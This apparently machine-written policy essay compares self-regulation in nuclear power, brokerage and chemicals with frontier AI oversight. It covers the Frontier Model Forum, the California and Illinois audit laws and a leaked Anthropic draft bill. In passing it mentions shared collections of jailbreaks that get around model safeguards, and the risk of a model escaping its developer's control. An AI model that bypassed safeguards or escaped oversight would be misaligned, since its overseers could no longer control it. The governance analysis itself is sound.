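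The law firm Eversheds Sutherland, which counts cases differently from FINRA, found 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, down 22 percent from 552 the year before. According to ThinkAdvisor (2026), the firm also found that total sanctions rose 77 percent, from $87 million to $154 million. Fines rose by only $16 million, and InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* reports that compensation to customers fell by about a third, to $15 million, so most of the increase must have come from surrendered profits. Chief Investment Officer's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose* attributes the increase largely to a $26 million fine on two Robinhood companies, but that fine can't explain all of it.

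An article in City Journal, the magazine of a free-market think tank, proposes a similar authority for digital technology. The industry would design it, and Congress would give it powers under a government supervisor. The article draws on a paper by Aram Gavoor, a law professor, who argues that effective self-regulation reduces the threat of outside regulation. That gives companies a reason to join, but also to do only enough to avoid legislation.

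### Self-regulation without penalties

The chemical industry set up its own programme, Responsible Care, in 1989. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people five years earlier, and the share of Americans with an unfavourable view of the industry rose from 40 to 58 percent during the 1980s. The main American trade association made all its members adopt the programme, which had six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

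The codes required companies to follow certain practices but set no targets for results. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste but could choose by how much. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

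King and Lenox tested the programme using 1987–1996 data on toxic emissions from 3,606 plants. They weighted the emissions by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same part of the industry. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. Members improved more slowly than non-members, although the difference was not statistically significant when the researchers controlled for fixed differences between companies. The industry's emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so a trade association could have cited progress that its programme did not cause.

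Perhaps members improved slowly because the companies that joined had stubborn pollution problems. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger dealt with this possibility in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* by looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. Local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey, for instance, might make membership more attractive to its owner but would not directly reduce pollution at the owner's plant in Louisiana.

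The study covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that the programme did not reduce pollution per employee. In several versions of the analysis, joining raised toxic air pollution by 7 to 9 percent, which is roughly a year's progress for the average plant, since it was improving by 6 percent a year.

A voluntary code can make things worse by helping careless companies avoid notice. King and Lenox compare membership to a "smoke screen" that makes companies look alike to outsiders. They also note that pollution mattered to the members mainly because it affected the industry's reputation, which a trade association can protect by changing public opinion instead of reducing pollution.

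Responsible Care now requires companies to have outside audits, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Overview*. Both studies cover only the years before that requirement, so they are evidence against self-regulation without checks or penalties, not against the present programme.

### Is frontier AI more like nuclear power or chemicals?

The programmes differ in whether anyone checks the members and what happens to those that fall short.

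| | Nuclear plants | Brokers | Chemicals before 2002 | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks a member? | INPO and the NRC | FINRA | The member itself | Mostly the company and testers it chooses |
| Penalty for falling short | Costlier insurance, or a shutdown by the NRC | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Expulsion, never used | None from the industry |
| Competition among members | Limited | Strong | Strong | Intense |

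The small number of frontier AI developers is an advantage. In a large group, each company may hope the others will protect the industry's reputation. King and Lenox explain that in a smaller group, one or two members may have so much to lose that they will do more than their share.

Rivalry makes cooperation much harder. Regulation limited competition between nuclear utilities, so one could help another run its reactor more safely without losing customers. An AI company that helped a competitor fix a dangerous fault could also help it launch a better product sooner.

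It would also be difficult to keep secrets during inspections. A useful inspector would need to see unreleased models, internal test results and perhaps training methods, all of which would interest a rival. Full-time inspectors who could not work for a competitor for a year or two afterwards would be safer than borrowed engineers. They would still need strict controls on what they could copy or pass on from memory, though controls on what they pass on from memory are hard to enforce.

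Much of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on people unconnected to the company that caused it. This is true of nuclear accidents too, but the Price-Anderson Act makes the rest of the industry pay some of the cost. Suppose a similar law made five AI developers share the cost of any disaster equally, and one of them had a 1 percent chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. Each of the other four would face an expected loss of $20 million a year from that company (0.01 × $10 billion ÷ 5), and would have a good reason to pay for inspections.

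Sharing costs without inspections could backfire, because a careless company would pay for only a fifth of the damage it caused. Sharing costs would also do little about a disaster that cost more than all five companies could pay.

Competition law is another obstacle. King and Lenox note that antitrust rules often limit the penalties companies in an industry can impose on each other. If several AI developers agreed to block a rival's model, they would be removing a competitor, even though they might also be protecting the public. A law could permit such decisions under active government supervision, which the Supreme Court required for state boards in the North Carolina dentists' case.

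### What the Frontier Model Forum can do

Leading AI developers launched an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023. The forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reports that all its members agreed in March 2025 to share information about threats, weaknesses and worrying new capabilities.

They have since exchanged details of security flaws and collections of jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around a model's safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, the Forum has also used the agreement to develop ways of handling requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack with a biological or cyber weapon. This sharing resembles how INPO passes on lessons from one plant to the others. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may well work on another's, so a quick warning could prevent harm.

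The Forum appears to have no power to police its members. The update calls the agreement voluntary and describes no inspections, ratings or penalties. The Forum could presumably expel a company, but expulsion would not stop that company from releasing a dangerous model, and losing access to shared warnings might make the model less safe.

In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) argued that voluntary sharing and formal incident reporting are different tools and that confusing them would make both work badly. This is a fair point, because an engineer will describe a weakness more openly to a colleague at another company if the description does not go straight to a government agency. But it also means that the Forum's sharing is not a replacement for reports that a regulator can act on.

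Rival developers can cooperate when their interests align. Ghaffary and Eastland (2026) reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share information about Chinese competitors that extract results from their models. All three gain from stopping this. Cooperation would be much harder if two of them had to tell the third to withdraw a profitable product.

### From a liability shield to a voluntary list

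Some lawmakers have tried to combine private expertise with public authority by having independent organisations check AI companies. The most ambitious version was California's original SB 813, introduced in 2025, which would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI systems. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains that certification would have given civil immunity for harm the system caused. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield" and described it as a defence against certain claims.

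That would have given companies a strong reason to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. A certifier that failed too many systems would have lost customers to one that passed them, and injured people would have lost the chance to sue.

The bill stalled in a Senate committee in May 2025 and came back the following January. LegiScan's *CA SB813* records that the final version passed the Assembly by 67 votes to 6 and the Senate by 39 to 0, and that Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 9, 2026. The signed version no longer included the shield. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, a court can consider an audit, but the audit does not decide the case.

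The law requires a state agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations" by January 2028, along with procedures for suspending or removing them. No AI company has to hire one, and *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the framework voluntary. The companies most in need of a check can therefore avoid one, as chemical companies could under Responsible Care.

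### Illinois makes audits compulsory

Illinois went further with SB 315, signed on July 6, 2026, which is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Annual audits start on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the audits apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

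California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither requires an audit. Together with the Illinois law, they give the industry something like the government backstop that the NRC provides for INPO, but a much weaker one, since the NRC can shut down a plant.

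*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the Illinois audits check whether a company followed its own published framework. An audit could expose a company that promised to test whether its models could help someone build bioweapons and then skipped the test. But a company that promised only "appropriate" testing would pass more easily. The chemical industry's codes had the same fault because each company chose its own targets.

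Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, and MS Law Group puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $3 million is about 0.6 percent of a year's revenue, and less for a larger one. A published report of a failed audit might worry customers and investors more than the fine would. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that OpenAI endorsed the law, which suggests the company does not expect the audits to be a great burden.

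### The leaked Anthropic bill

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess frontier developers and their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the evaluators would not need a licence.

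An evaluator that found an imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment. That could be too late. If the evaluator found the danger in the first week of a two-month assessment, the 72 hours would not start for about seven more weeks.

The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A high threshold protects companies from arbitrary bans, but evaluators may often find a model worrying without being able to show that disaster is imminent. A safety regulator should be able to delay a release while they investigate.

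Anthropic called the proposals "sensible policies". *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The draft would also override some state laws. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic has promised to revise part of the bill. But if the final version still overrides state laws, the Illinois audits might never take place.

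### Who would regulate the auditors?

California has the most detailed answer so far. Starting in January 2029, a second law that Newsom signed with SB 813 will bar anyone not on a public register from selling or carrying out an AI audit needed to comply with state law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* explains that the public can report an auditor's misconduct, and the state can investigate, remove the auditor and refer the case to the attorney general. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws and that a software trade association opposed them, partly because AI standards were still developing.

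The rules deal with obvious conflicts of interest but leave some important ones. SB 813 and the Anthropic draft both let an AI company pay its own auditor as long as the payment does not depend on the result, but the company can still hire a different auditor the next year. If an audit brings in $2 million a year, an auditor who expects to keep the client for five years has $10 million of business at stake. A state could remove this incentive to please the company by choosing the auditor and charging the company a fixed fee.

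The prospect of a job at the audited company creates a similar problem. An earlier version of California's register law would have barred auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting a job there only while they are working on the audit.

It is also unclear what a good AI audit consists of. According to Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that the field lacks objective standards for judging auditors and that a register without them would "breed distrust". A registration number could indeed make a poor auditor look trustworthy. But the state could write basic requirements now, such as keeping the evidence behind each conclusion, and add technical ones as testing improves.

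Complaints alone would probably not catch careless auditors, because a company that has just passed an audit has little reason to complain. Financial auditors now face routine inspections for this reason, but California's register law, as CalMatters summarises it, does not provide for them.

Inspecting AI auditors would be fairly cheap because there are so few frontier developers. If ten companies each had one audit a year and the state picked two of the ten at random to repeat, an auditor with three of those clients would have a 53 percent chance of being checked at least once a year (1 − 7/10 × 6/9). The inspectors would need access to the same models and enough technical skill to rerun the important tests. Without both, they would only be checking the paperwork.
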